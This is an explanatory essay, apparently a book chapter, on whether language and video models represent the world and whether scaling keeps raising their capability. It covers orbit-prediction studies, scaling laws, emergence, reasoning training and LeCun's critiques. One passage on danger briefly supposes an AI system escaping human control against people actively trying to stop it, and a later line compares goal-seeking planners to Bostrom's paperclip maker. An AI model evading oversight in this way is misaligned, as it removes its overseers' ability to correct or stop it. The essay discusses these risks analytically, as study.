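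This evidence comes from a company studying its own product, and from cases the researchers selected because their method worked on them. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then captures a small part of what happens in the model. They found planned rhymes in only about half of the poems. The experiments on the real model make the individual findings credible, but cannot establish how much of its behaviour works this way.

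### Orbits without gravity

Vafa and colleagues chose a test from the history of science. In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later found the reason, a force that grows with the two masses and shrinks with the square of the distance between them:

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

Newton's law of gravitation explains why planets move in ellipses, and it also applies to problems that don't involve planets. The researchers wanted to know whether a network that learned to predict orbits would also learn this law.

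Researchers trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, each written out as a sequence of positions. Its predictions for new systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation. They then trained it briefly to output the force on each planet, and used a program that searches for formulas to find one that fit its answers. If the model had already represented the masses and distances, this should have been easy. Instead, its force predictions were inaccurate, and the search found a different law for each of five samples of solar systems. In one of these laws, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. The researchers also ran the search on a simple predictor that had the true masses and positions, and it recovered Newton's law all five times, so the search method did not cause the failure.

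They also ran a small test on three leading chatbots of the time, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received the path of a planet with the force filled in at 10 of 450 points, and had to supply the rest. The answers were mostly poor. All three could have recited Newton's law, but the instructions did not mention that the numbers were forces, and the models did not infer this. The test covered only five solar systems, and newer models have since replaced all three.

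A follow-up paper, *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), traced much of the failure to the design of the orbit model. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens. The network began training with no information that token 3,000 lies next to token 3,001, and it never fully learned how the tokens were arranged in space. Without reliable distances, it could hardly find a law that depends on distance. Liu and colleagues instead supplied positions as ordinary numbers and added random noise during training, so that the network learned to recover from small errors. Its internal state then contained an almost exact description of each orbit as an ellipse, the shape Kepler had identified.

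To get the network to learn Newton's law, the researchers also had to limit it to the two latest positions instead of the last hundred. Two positions are all the law requires over a short interval. A simple probe could then read the force from the network's internal state almost perfectly.

A standard network can therefore represent the law, but these researchers already knew the law and chose the restriction to suit it. They also relied on probes and did not repeat the test of learning something new, so we don't know whether their network would have passed. Perhaps the most informative result is that the version with ellipses predicted long stretches of orbit better than the version with forces. Training for prediction favours whatever predicts best on the available data, which is sometimes a good summary of the data rather than the mechanism that produced it.

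### Do image and video generators represent space and physics?

The same question applies to image generators. Stable Diffusion was trained on two-dimensional images with no information about distance. Using probes like those in the Othello work, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg found in *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2023) that the model still represented how far away each part of a scene was. They found another representation that separated the main object from the background. Both appeared in the early steps of noise removal, when the picture still looks like static to a person. Altering them changed the finished image, so the model was using them.

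Video is a harder test, since objects in a clip should also move correctly. OpenAI called video generators "world simulators" in its report on the Sora model in early 2024. Later that year, Kang and colleagues trained video generators on simple simulated scenes of moving and colliding shapes, where they could compare every frame with the laws of motion. The generators did very well on scenes like those in training but failed on speeds and sizes outside that range. They seemed to copy the most similar training example, matching by colour before shape. For example, a generator trained on red balls and blue squares would turn a blue ball into a square.

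Commercial generators have become much better since then. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) gives the example of a basketball bouncing down a staircase, which Google's Veo 3 can show with realistic gravity and momentum. But errors remained common enough that *WorldModelBench* (2025) tests for five kinds: objects that start moving for no reason, change shape, pass through each other or float, and liquids that flow unnaturally.

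*Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025), by Google researchers, makes the broadest claim for these systems. The researchers gave Veo 3 a picture and an instruction, and treated the eight-second clip it produced as its answer. It could trace the edges of objects, complete symmetrical patterns and find a path through a maze, although nobody had trained it for those tasks. It did much better than Veo 2, which came out about half a year earlier. These results resemble GPT-3's success with new word puzzles. However, a language model rewrites the user's instruction before Veo makes a clip, and the researchers acknowledge that for some tasks the solution probably comes from the language model. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) raises a similar doubt about ordinary clips. An apple may fall because the generator represents the dynamics of the scene,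 or because the text asked for a falling apple.

Interactive generators avoid part of this problem, because the user's next action is not in the original description. Google DeepMind announced Genie 3 in August 2025, and Google opened a version to some subscribers in January 2026. It generates a scene frame by frame as a person walks around in it, and keeps the scene consistent for a few minutes. If the user paints a wall, turns away and looks back, the paint is usually still there. This consistency requires some record of the scene, but it is a much weaker achievement than getting the physics right.

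*World Models*, a June 2026 survey, concludes that current video generators capture regularities that usually accompany physical behaviour, such as objects falling downward, but do not enforce physical laws. It leaves open whether watching video can ever be enough, or whether a system has to act on the world and observe the results. LeCun has proposed a design that predicts abstract descriptions of a video instead of its pixels.

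### How much this matters for danger

A system can do harm without understanding anything, and sometimes because it doesn't understand. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* describes how Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them". It also warns that extremists could use generated text to fill their recruitment forums. A fake video can deceive people even if its shadows are wrong, and working malicious code does the same damage whether the system that wrote it relied on a model of the world or a set of heuristics. Someone who believes the models only imitate their training data can still have good reason to worry about misuse.

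Understanding matters more in new situations. To escape human control, an AI system would have to deal with people who were actively trying to stop it and who changed their methods as it acted. No training set contains that situation, and a system that relied on resemblance to past examples would probably fail at some point. Liu and colleagues speculate that a system needs to represent the mechanism behind its data to cope with radically new cases. Vafa and colleagues have some direct evidence. They trained five kinds of network on Othello, and those that made more use of the true board when learning something new also tended to do better on new tasks that depended on the board.

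The evidence so far suggests that networks represent what their training rewards them for representing, sometimes in surprising depth, and use shortcuts where these work just as well. This falls between parroting and a general understanding of the world. The reliance on shortcuts should make the more ambitious kinds of harm harder for them, but it also makes them harder to test. The first orbit model would have looked almost flawless in tests that covered only orbits, and those tests would have given no warning that it would fail when the researchers asked it about forces.

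## Does more computing power keep making them more capable?

The second premise of the case for danger is that the models' abilities keep growing. When ChatGPT appeared, the main reason to expect this was the scaling law. A language model predicts text better when its developers make it larger and train it on more text, and they can estimate the improvement in advance. Wei (2024) pointed out in *Intuitions on Language Models* that the improvement had stayed smooth while computing power grew ten-million-fold. OpenAI had predicted some of GPT-4's results from models that used as little as a ten-thousandth of its computing power.

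### A formula for prediction

The best-known scaling law comes from DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted a formula to the results. With the constants that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives for it, the formula is:

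loss = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28

The loss is the average pretraining penalty per token, so lower is better. *N* is the number of parameters, which are mostly the network's weights, and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. No model can get below 1.69, because even a perfect predictor can't know exactly what a person will write next. The term with *N* is the extra error from the network's limited size, and the term with *D* is the extra error from the limited amount of text.

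| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Ten times Chinchilla | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
| A hundred times Chinchilla | 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 0.017 | 0.045 | 1.75 |

Training a model takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* arithmetic operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that DeepMind's Gopher was too large for the amount of text it learned from. To test this, they built Chinchilla, another DeepMind model, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text, so that training it took about as much computing as training Gopher. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide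 range of tasks. They advised developers to double the text whenever they double the size of the model, keeping to about 20 tokens per parameter. Many developers now use far more text than that, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run than a larger one of similar ability.

The model in the third row of the table uses a hundred times as much computing power as Chinchilla, but its loss is only 0.12 lower. The average probability it gives the right token rises from about 14% to about 16%. Another hundredfold increase lowers the loss by only about half as much, 0.06, so under the law models keep improving, but each equal reduction in loss takes far more computing power than the last.

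The constants were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed the data from the original plots and found that the formula did not fit it. The fitting program had stopped too early, and DeepMind had rounded the published constants too coarsely. The stated margins of error were also so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 experiments, when the team had probably run fewer than 500. The corrected fit still supported the advice about size and text. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that when researchers fit the formula to small training runs, its forecasts get worse the larger the run being predicted. The last two rows of the table are therefore only a rough guide.

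### Do new abilities appear suddenly?

Developers could not predict what a model will be able to do from its loss alone, even if they could forecast the loss exactly. The loss is an average over all tokens, including commas and stock phrases, so learning an important skill may barely change it. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and the probability a model gives these answers rises from 10% to 90%. The model has practically learned arithmetic, but its average loss has fallen by only 0.0002.

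Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called abilities "emergent" if larger models have them and smaller ones lack them, and argued that extrapolating from the smaller models is not enough to predict them. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) describes performance that stays at a trivial level as computing power grows, then rises sharply at a point nobody knew in advance. If dangerous abilities arrive this way, tests on current models give little warning of what future models will be able to do.

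Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps come from the choice of score. For example, a model might be asked for a sum whose answer has ten digits, with the same independent chance of error on each digit. At 50% accuracy per digit, it gets the whole answer right 0.1% of the time. At 80% the figure is 11%, at 90% it is 35%, and at 99% it is 90%. Gradual progress in the share of correct digits therefore looks like almost no progress and then a leap to a researcher who counts only perfect answers.

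This explains many of the graphs well and gives researchers a practical way to get earlier warning. But sometimes the all-or-nothing score matters most. A bank transfer goes to the wrong account even if nine of the ten digits are correct, and a malicious program that almost works does nothing. So the ability to do real harm can still arrive abruptly, even if the underlying skill grew slowly.

Researchers also need to know which gradual measure to watch. Schaeffer and colleagues returned to this problem in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), a study of multiple-choice tests. A model's score on these tests depends on the probabilities it gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. If training raises the probability of the right option from 10% to 20%, but raises that of a tempting wrong one from 8% to 22%, the model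 switches to the wrong answer even though it now gives the right one a higher probability.

Some jumps in ability also remain when researchers change how they score the models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, reports that training runs that differ only in their random starting point can fall into two groups, one with the ability and one without. In such cases the average over many runs rises gradually, but a company that can afford only one run can't tell from that average which group its model will fall into.

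### The slowdown of 2024

In November 2024 The Information and Bloomberg reported that the leading companies' newest models were improving less than the companies had hoped. This led many people to conclude that scaling up models no longer made them much more capable.

Outsiders could not check this until two years later, when OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of the company's models in Pachocki (2026), *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Anthropic's chief science officer followed with Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. OpenAI's figures measure how well each model predicts a fixed sample of the company's own code, so they are not comparable with Anthropic's or with the losses in the table above.

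The reports of a slowdown were largely right about pretraining at OpenAI. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and GPT-5.2's was little better almost three years later, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model released in February 2025, whose loss was clearly lower. Greater size therefore still improved prediction, but models that had improved in another way soon overshadowed GPT-4.5.

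The following figures come from Kaplan's post, as reported in the Chinese news article *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026). The capability score combines results from many tests, and higher is better.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

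GPT-4o, o1 and o3 predicted text almost equally well, yet o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o on capability tests. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored lower on the tests. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also predicted text almost equally well, while their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

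The score is Anthropic's version of an index based on a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). The method assumes that each model has a single level of capability and each test a single level of difficulty. A model should score 50% on a test whose difficulty equals its capability, and its expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as tests get easier. A program finds the levels that best fit 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 tests, which lets researchers compare models that never took the same test. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that scales of this kind, unlike a thermometer's, don't have units of constant size. A rise from 127 to 137 may not be as large an improvement as one from 139 to 149, so whether models seem to be "hitting a wall" or "improving exponentially" depends partly on the scale. The order of the models in the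 table is more reliable than the distances between them.

### Reasoning as a new use of computing power

The change from GPT-4o to o1 came from training on problems with checkable answers, the method that produced reasoning models. DeepSeek demonstrated the effect of this training unusually clearly in January 2025. Its researchers took a pretrained model and rewarded it for correct answers, without first showing it any worked solutions. The model's average score on the AIME, an American school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. When the researchers let it attempt each problem 64 times and took the most common answer, the score was 86.7%.

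These results suggest that, besides pretraining, developers can use computing power to give a model more practice and to let it work longer on each question. Pretraining still matters, because practice can only strengthen something the model already does occasionally. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) describes pretraining as the source of a model's knowledge and post-training as what lets the model access it.

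Progress sped up at about the time reasoning training spread. The best score on the capability index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist noticed in November 2026 that this acceleration came from OpenAI's models, and that Anthropic's had a similar one in late 2025. Each company may have sped up once, when it adopted reasoning training on a large scale. If so, the faster pace may come from a single discovery, and there is no reason to expect the pace to keep doubling.

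Then pretraining began to improve quickly again. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the measurement produced the shape of the curve, and OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code is small. But Anthropic's loss also fell, from 0.279 in February 2025 to 0.225 in an unreleased model in November 2026, so measurement error probably doesn't explain all of the improvement. Capability scores have not accelerated nearly as much as the decline in OpenAI's loss.

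### Results in mathematics

The most dramatic gains have been in mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems from the research group Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. In July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of Tier 4. QbitAI reported that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI system had been able to solve. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that it had become too easy to show differences between the best models.

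Unsolved problems avoid a weakness of benchmarks, which is that the answers, or something close to them, might have been in the training data. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, an old claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions.

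OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem followed in September. The problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each, asks whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. OpenAI's computer-checked proof shows that they can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to Live Science, about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours. If they all ran throughout, that is about a century of machine work. Credit is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, but OpenAI denies seeing that work.

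In October, OpenAI published a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. In November, mathematicians using AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859. In December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology.

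Pachocki links this burst to pretraining. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI says that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and that further transformative abilities should appear between 0.70 and 0.68. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. This repeats the dispute over emergence with much more at stake, since the loss curve could be extrapolated but the mathematics still came as a surprise.

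Mathematics is also unusually well suited to reasoning training, because a program can check a final answer or a formal proof but not a business strategy or a peace plan. Ho and colleagues found some evidence that abilities depend on what each company trains for. Claude models did better on a programming test than their overall level predicted and worse on one that involved images, while Google's tended to do the reverse. Skill at checkable tasks can still be dangerous, because it is also easy to check whether a program has broken into a computer.

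### Computing power or better methods?

Kaplan argues that better algorithms, rather than larger training runs, have driven most of the recent growth in capability. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which is less than many outsiders had assumed. That figure is about 170 times Chinchilla's total. A reader commenting under backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed out that "most" does not rule out the very largest models having used more.

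Researchers estimate the effect of better methods by measuring how much less computing power a newer model needs to match an older one. Ho and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed falls to about a sixth each year. At that rate, a result that takes 600 days of computing today would take 100 days with next year's methods.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested the question directly by training small models with every combination of methods and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better text made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together they made it about 44 times as efficient, which is a little under a doubling each year and far below the estimate from Ho and colleagues.

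The two results measure different things. Patel and Han left out reasoning training, and their largest runs used less than a fifty-thousandth of Chinchilla's computing power. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements bring substantial gains only in large models. In the paper's invented example, a new design might cut the cost of a small run by 10% and that of a large run by three quarters. In such cases it makes little sense to credit the gain to the design or the computing power alone, because each is worth little without the other.

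Researchers also need computing power to find better methods. Kaplan still regards it as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because researchers use it to test their ideas. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) uses a simple model in which the rate of progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45, where the labour can come from people or AI. In this model, doubling the computing power for experiments speeds up progress by 37%, and doubling both inputs doubles it. Companies that stopped buying chips would therefore also make slower algorithmic progress.

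Developers may run short of training text before they run short of chips. Patel and Han point out that people are not producing a second internet, and that developers can filter the existing one only so many times. Models can write new training text, and although Patel and Han did not test how well this works, they have no particular reason to expect it to fail.

The shift toward better methods makes the technology harder to regulate. Laws in California and New York use a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations to identify the models that need the strictest safety measures, but several of the most capable Claude models fall below it. Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10²⁵. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, developers will be able to match a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today with fewer than 10²⁵ in about fifteen months.

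## Is text prediction a dead end?

LeCun and several other researchers expect language models to stop short of general intelligence, though they have no doubt that some machine will eventually match people. If they are right, the second premise of the case for danger fails at some point, but perhaps too late to prevent serious harm.

### Do small errors add up?

LeCun's best-known argument is a piece of arithmetic, which he presented in March 2023 on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". "Autoregressive" refers to the way a language model adds each new token to its own input. LeCun supposed that every token has a probability *e* of leading the answer away from all the correct ones. If errors are independent of each other and the model never recovers from one, the probability that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is:

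(1 − *e*)^*n*

The same formula applies to a plan of *n* steps.

| Error rate per step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | about 6,930 steps |

LeCun argued that training can lower the error rate but can't bring it to zero, so the model will always fail at a long enough task. He was still calling these models doomed at a seminar in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar*.

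Miranda (2026) notes in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the algebra is correct, so the dispute is about whether real models meet its assumptions. According to Sawtell-Rickson (2025) in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, LeCun conceded in a 2024 interview that the independence of errors is a strong assumption. The assumption that models never recover from errors matters even more. Mathematicians also make mistakes in long proofs, but they reread their work and correct it. If a model makes an error in 1% of its steps but corrects nine in ten of them, its effective error rate is 0.1%, and it completes 1,000 steps without an uncorrected error 37% of the time instead of almost never.

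There was good reason to doubt that models would learn to correct their own mistakes, because most published text has already had its mistakes removed. The blog post *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* describes the data that seemed to be missing as a collection of models' own mistakes followed by corrections, which would have to be many times larger than the internet. Reasoning training doesn't need this collection, because the model makes its own mistakes during practice and earns the reward only if it still reaches the right answer.

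In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues measured how errors accumulate on a task that needs no planning or knowledge. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right. But Qwen3-32B, the best of the models that answered without reasoning first, got through 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its attempts.

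Errors were not independent, as they are in LeCun's formula. In models without reasoning training, earlier errors made later ones more likely, which was worse than the formula assumes. When the researchers altered the record of the conversation to include more wrong totals, these models made more new mistakes. A program trained to continue text may continue a record full of errors with more errors. Larger models had the same weakness, but models with reasoning training did not. Their accuracy on the hundredth turn held steady even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

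In another version, the models received all the words at once. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete even four steps, while R1, its reasoning counterpart, completed over 100. GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps with a success rate of at least 80%. Under LeCun's formula, that would require an error rate of about one in 10,000 per step.

The formula can therefore support optimism about the models as well as pessimism. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% looks like a tiny gain on a test of single steps, but it makes tasks ten times as long feasible. Sinha and colleagues point out that adding numbers is much simpler than real work, which involves many possible actions and more than one good plan. LeCun's argument remains strongest when a model can't detect its own mistake, as with a business decision whose results take a year to show.

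### Do they fail on unfamiliar problems?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks can handle new cases only if these resemble their training examples. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he discussed a small network trained to copy binary numbers that all ended in 0. A person who had seen a few examples would copy 1111 correctly, but the network would output 1110, because the last digit had always been 0 in training. The video generators that turned a blue ball into a square failed in much the same way. Marcus wants systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, like those in ordinary computer programs.

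In 2019 François Chollet, then a Google engineer, designed a test of this weakness called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for instance by filling every closed shape with yellow, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. The rules differ from puzzle to puzzle, so memorising answers helps little. Most AI systems scored below 20% until 2024, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). The winner of the 2024 contest reached 55.5%. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning score on a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, was 24.03% in 2025 and 91.25% in 2026.

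Contestants have to run their systems offline on limited hardware, which rules out the leading commercial models. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. The entry used an open-weight language model compressed to fit on four graphics chips. Several agents wrote and tested short programs that might express the hidden rule, and a further stage inspected and revised the results.

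This looks a lot like the combination Marcus recommended, with a neural network proposing rules and an ordinary program carrying them out. Case and Danger give more direct support for it in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. They built a solver without a neural network and combined it with the winning system of 2025. Together the two scored 31.53%, better than either alone. But in Frieder's system the language model wrote the rules itself, as code, so even if Marcus is right that symbols are necessary, a text predictor can supply them.

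The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of simple games without instructions. The player has to find out what each action does and what counts as winning. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines the score for each level as the square of the player's efficiency relative to a human. An AI that needs 100 actions where the human needed 10 gets (10/100)², or 1%, so it can't do well by trying things at random.

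In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on these games when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when the test software also preserved its earlier reasoning, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It wrote down the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules, in a shorthand it made up, and used them to plan. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that preserving reasoning had a similar effect on GPT-5.6 Sol. So some of the earlier failures came from lost memory rather than an inability to deal with something new.

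These results seriously weaken the claim that language models can't handle unfamiliar problems, because Chollet designed the tests to expose that limitation. They don't refute it completely, since ARC games have few rules and respond immediately to every action, and developers can train on the published practice puzzles. Someone starting a new job or negotiating with a stranger has none of these advantages.

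Apple researchers made a related charge in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which many readers took as proof that reasoning models don't really reason. The researchers tested models on puzzles whose difficulty they could adjust, such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on easy puzzles. Reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, but both kinds scored zero on the hardest.

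The first widely read reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which Anthropic's Claude Opus mostly wrote, objected that some of the puzzles had no solution and that others needed longer answers than the models could give. It concluded that the test had failed to distinguish "reasoning from typing". Sinha and colleagues explained the failures more generally as mistakes in carrying out a correct method, which the models had followed for many moves before going wrong.

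Solving the Tower of Hanoi with *n* discs takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves, so even rare mistakes can matter a great deal. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right, and never repairs a mistake, would solve the puzzle 88% of the time with seven discs, 36% with ten and 2% with twelve. Its score would fall sharply even though its accuracy on each move stayed the same. The Apple paper is better evidence that a language model is less reliable than a ten-line program at tasks that require thousands of mechanical moves. Developers can avoid much of this problem by letting the model write and run the program.

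### Can they learn from the world?

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models learn what a person would say, while animals learn what happens when they act. Because the models have no goal in the world, he said, they have no standard for ranking one outcome above another, and they can't learn on the job.

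Reasoning training partly addresses this, since it gives the model a goal and rewards it for results. But learning normally stops when training ends, as it did for GPT-4. Continual learning is hard for neural networks because they tend to lose old skills as they acquire new ones. Researchers described this "catastrophic forgetting" in 1989 and still have no general solution.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, takes a middle position. In January 2026 he said that current systems were "nowhere near" general intelligence, by which he means all human cognitive abilities, including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists. Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, reports that Hassabis thought they still lacked learning from a few examples, continual learning, long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning. Hassabis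 thought that "one or two more breakthroughs" might be enough and gave general intelligence a 50% chance of arriving within the decade. He also thought it much harder to make an important conjecture than to prove one, and this year's mathematical results are mostly proofs of other people's conjectures or counterexamples to them.

Written notes can replace some continual learning. In Frieder's system for ARC-AGI-3, agents recorded confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files, and consulted them later. The system scored 75.56% without training on the test games. This worked over nine hours, but a model that spends a year at a company would accumulate far more notes than it could usefully reread. Some skills, such as riding a bicycle, are also hard to put into notes.

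LeCun places most weight on physical experience. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, dozens of times as much as the text used to train a large language model. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reported that he made this case again in July. The estimate assumes that the optic nerves carry 20 megabytes a second. *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun* found another figure of about 2 megabytes a second, which would reduce the total to a tenth. It added that the amount of useful information is probably far smaller still, since a child staring at a wall learns little from most of those bytes. People born blind also learn to reason about objects and causes, so large amounts of visual data can't be essential.

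The models look worse when only words are compared. By the age of 13 a child has heard perhaps 100 million words, while a large model trains on ten trillion tokens or more, about 100,000 times as many. Companies can tolerate this inefficiency because they train a model once and then run millions of copies. The inefficiency matters more where examples are scarce, as they are in a new kind of crisis.

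By October 2026, LeCun had exempted mathematics and software development from his criticism. He said in Seoul that current AI otherwise replays what humanity already knows (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He explained that code and mathematics are predictable sequences, unlike most of the real world (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). His evidence is that no robot can do what a ten-year-old can do without training, and no car can drive itself everywhere, although teenagers learn to drive in a few hours of practice.

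The gap in robotics is real, but predictability is a doubtful explanation for the success in mathematics. Nobody could have predicted the next line of a proof that mathematicians had spent decades failing to find. If models succeed in mathematics because programs can check the results, they should also improve wherever developers find an easy way to check results. That might include robotics, where a simulator can show whether a robot dropped a cup.

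### LeCun's alternative

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 to found AMI Labs, which raised a reported $1 billion. The company is developing a design he calls a joint-embedding predictive architecture. One network, the encoder, turns a scene into a list of numbers that should capture what matters in it. A second network uses those numbers and a possible action to predict the numbers for the next scene. Training reduces the difference between the predicted numbers and those the encoder produces for the actual next scene.

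When a camera films a car approaching a junction lined with trees, a generator that predicts pixels has to predict the position of every leaf, which is impossible and makes no difference to the driver. LeCun's design can ignore the leaves and keep the position of the car. But an encoder that is free to discard detail can also give every scene the same numbers. The predictions would then be perfect but useless, so designers have to add something to the training to prevent this.

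To act, the system predicts the results of many possible sequences of actions and chooses the one that ends closest to its goal. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that V-JEPA 2-AC, a version built at Meta, took about 16 seconds to plan each action, compared with about four minutes for a system that generated pixels. This is a real advantage, but 16 seconds is still a long delay between a robot's movements.

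LeCun argues that a system cannot be made to act safely unless it can predict the consequences of its actions. He may well be right, but a machine that searches for the actions most likely to achieve a goal resembles Bostrom's paperclip maker more closely than a chatbot does. If LeCun is also right that such machines are the best route to general intelligence, older fears like Bostrom's become more relevant.

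### How long would a new method take?

People who think language models are a dead end often conclude that general intelligence is far away. The blogger Scott Alexander disputes that step in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). Suppose general intelligence needs an advance as large as the transformer, which is nine years old. Alexander applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted *t* years has this probability of lasting at least *x* more:

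*t* / (*t* + *x*)

With *t* = 9, the next such advance has a 50% chance of arriving within nine years and a 25% chance of arriving within three. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the figures are 16 years and about five years.

Alexander also expects the laboratories to adopt a new method quickly. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but companies spent most of that time building the computing power they now have. While the current method works, they have little reason to switch. If it stopped working, they would try alternatives researchers had already proposed, and progress might resume within months.

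Lindy's law is weak evidence because it uses only the age of the last advance. The same formula gives a 10% chance that the next one will take more than 81 years, while counting from reasoning models in 2024 gives a median of two years. Catastrophic forgetting remains unsolved after more than three decades of research. A method that learns from physical experience might also need robots and recordings that no laboratory owns and that existing data centres would not supply.

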